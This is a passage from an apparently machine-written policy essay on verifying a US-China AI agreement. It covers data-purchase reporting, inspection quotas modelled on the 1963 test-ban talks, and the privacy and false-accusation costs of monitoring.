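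Krawec rates voluntary reports by AI companies as moderately feasible. A full inventory of each data center's hardware would be more informative, but Krawec considers it hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand one.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns against treating nuclear verification as a single model. The IAEA checks that countries' civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check one another's weapons under negotiated rules. People who borrow ideas for AI often switch between these two models without noticing. A regime for monitoring AI companies could resemble the IAEA's work, with regular visits and access to suppliers' records. Two rival governments would accept much less access, and each would insist on reaching its own conclusions.

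Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political more than technical, and they expect the same for AI. They also call definitions "really annoying (and critical)", and the health ministry in the example would have had trouble with them.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, recommends that governments turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledges that these methods are at different stages of maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Applied to data, this advice would rule out a promise such as "we are not collecting data for dangerous AI", because no inspector could test it. It would allow a promise to report every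 purchase of more than 10,000 practice tasks, which inspectors could check at least against suppliers' records.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a well-designed regime leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this decision with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

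Both sides chose their number by judging how much uncertainty, and how much spying, they could tolerate, not by scientific calculation. If 70 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 4% chance of including it and seven would have had a 10% chance. Inspectors would have chosen better than at random, and the risk of being caught might have deterred some cheating, but nobody could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

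The draft agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, a limit also chosen for political reasons. Twenty would be far too few to search for small clusters at random, which could take thousands of visits, but might be enough to follow up on good leads. The quality of the other signals therefore matters more than whether the limit is 15 or 25.

Daley considers a more modest agreement than the draft. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out, so each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this could suit both sides if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that believes it is about to win permanently would have little reason to take part.

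Daley argues that evidence of compliance also contains secrets. Inspectors who see enough to be sure may also see something their own government can exploit. If the agreement limits what they see, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them infer other things from the same records.

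This problem is especially serious for data records, because a company's orders for practice tasks reveal much more than its power meter does.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proving a negative as another challenge. This burden applies to data as much as to chips, because a developer can show where its declared data came from but not that it has no other data.

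### What the monitoring would cost

The most serious harm to privacy would come from watching ordinary web use. To search the internet for crawlers that pose as people, a government would need records of what everybody reads, including people looking up an illness or an opposition party. More than five billion people use the internet, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them would produce over 500,000 false suspects. Librarians, journalists and academics also collect web pages in bulk, and some of them would probably stop if it drew the attention of an intelligence agency.

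Companies would lose some of their secrets. Under the draft agreement, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If data suppliers had to report their orders, each government would learn what the other country's developers were buying and would be tempted to tell its own companies.

Cryptography could reduce this loss. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed calculation on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. Suppliers could use something similar to check whether a buyer had split a large order among them, and disclose only that buyer. These methods can show that the calculation was correct, but not that a supplier entered all its orders or that the buyer gave its real name.

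Some of Scher's mechanisms would also burden researchers by putting monitoring software on their computers, requiring approval before they publish, or making them work in secure rooms. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The drafters answer a similar objection by arguing that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not convince anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

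False accusations could be the most dangerous drawback of monitoring, because the draft permits military force. It does require credible evidence and treats force as a last resort. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement. A sensible rule would match the response to the evidence. An unexplained data order could justify a question, and an order combined with unexplained computing could justify a visit. No data trace should justify an attack, because such traces can't show that a dangerous model exists.

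A monitoring regime could avoid most of the intrusion on privacy by collecting records of large orders from data suppliers, published crawler totals and companies' own disclosures instead of individual browsing records. It would miss a careful crawler that imitates human readers, but that seems acceptable because a state with an old copy of the web may not need to crawl at all.
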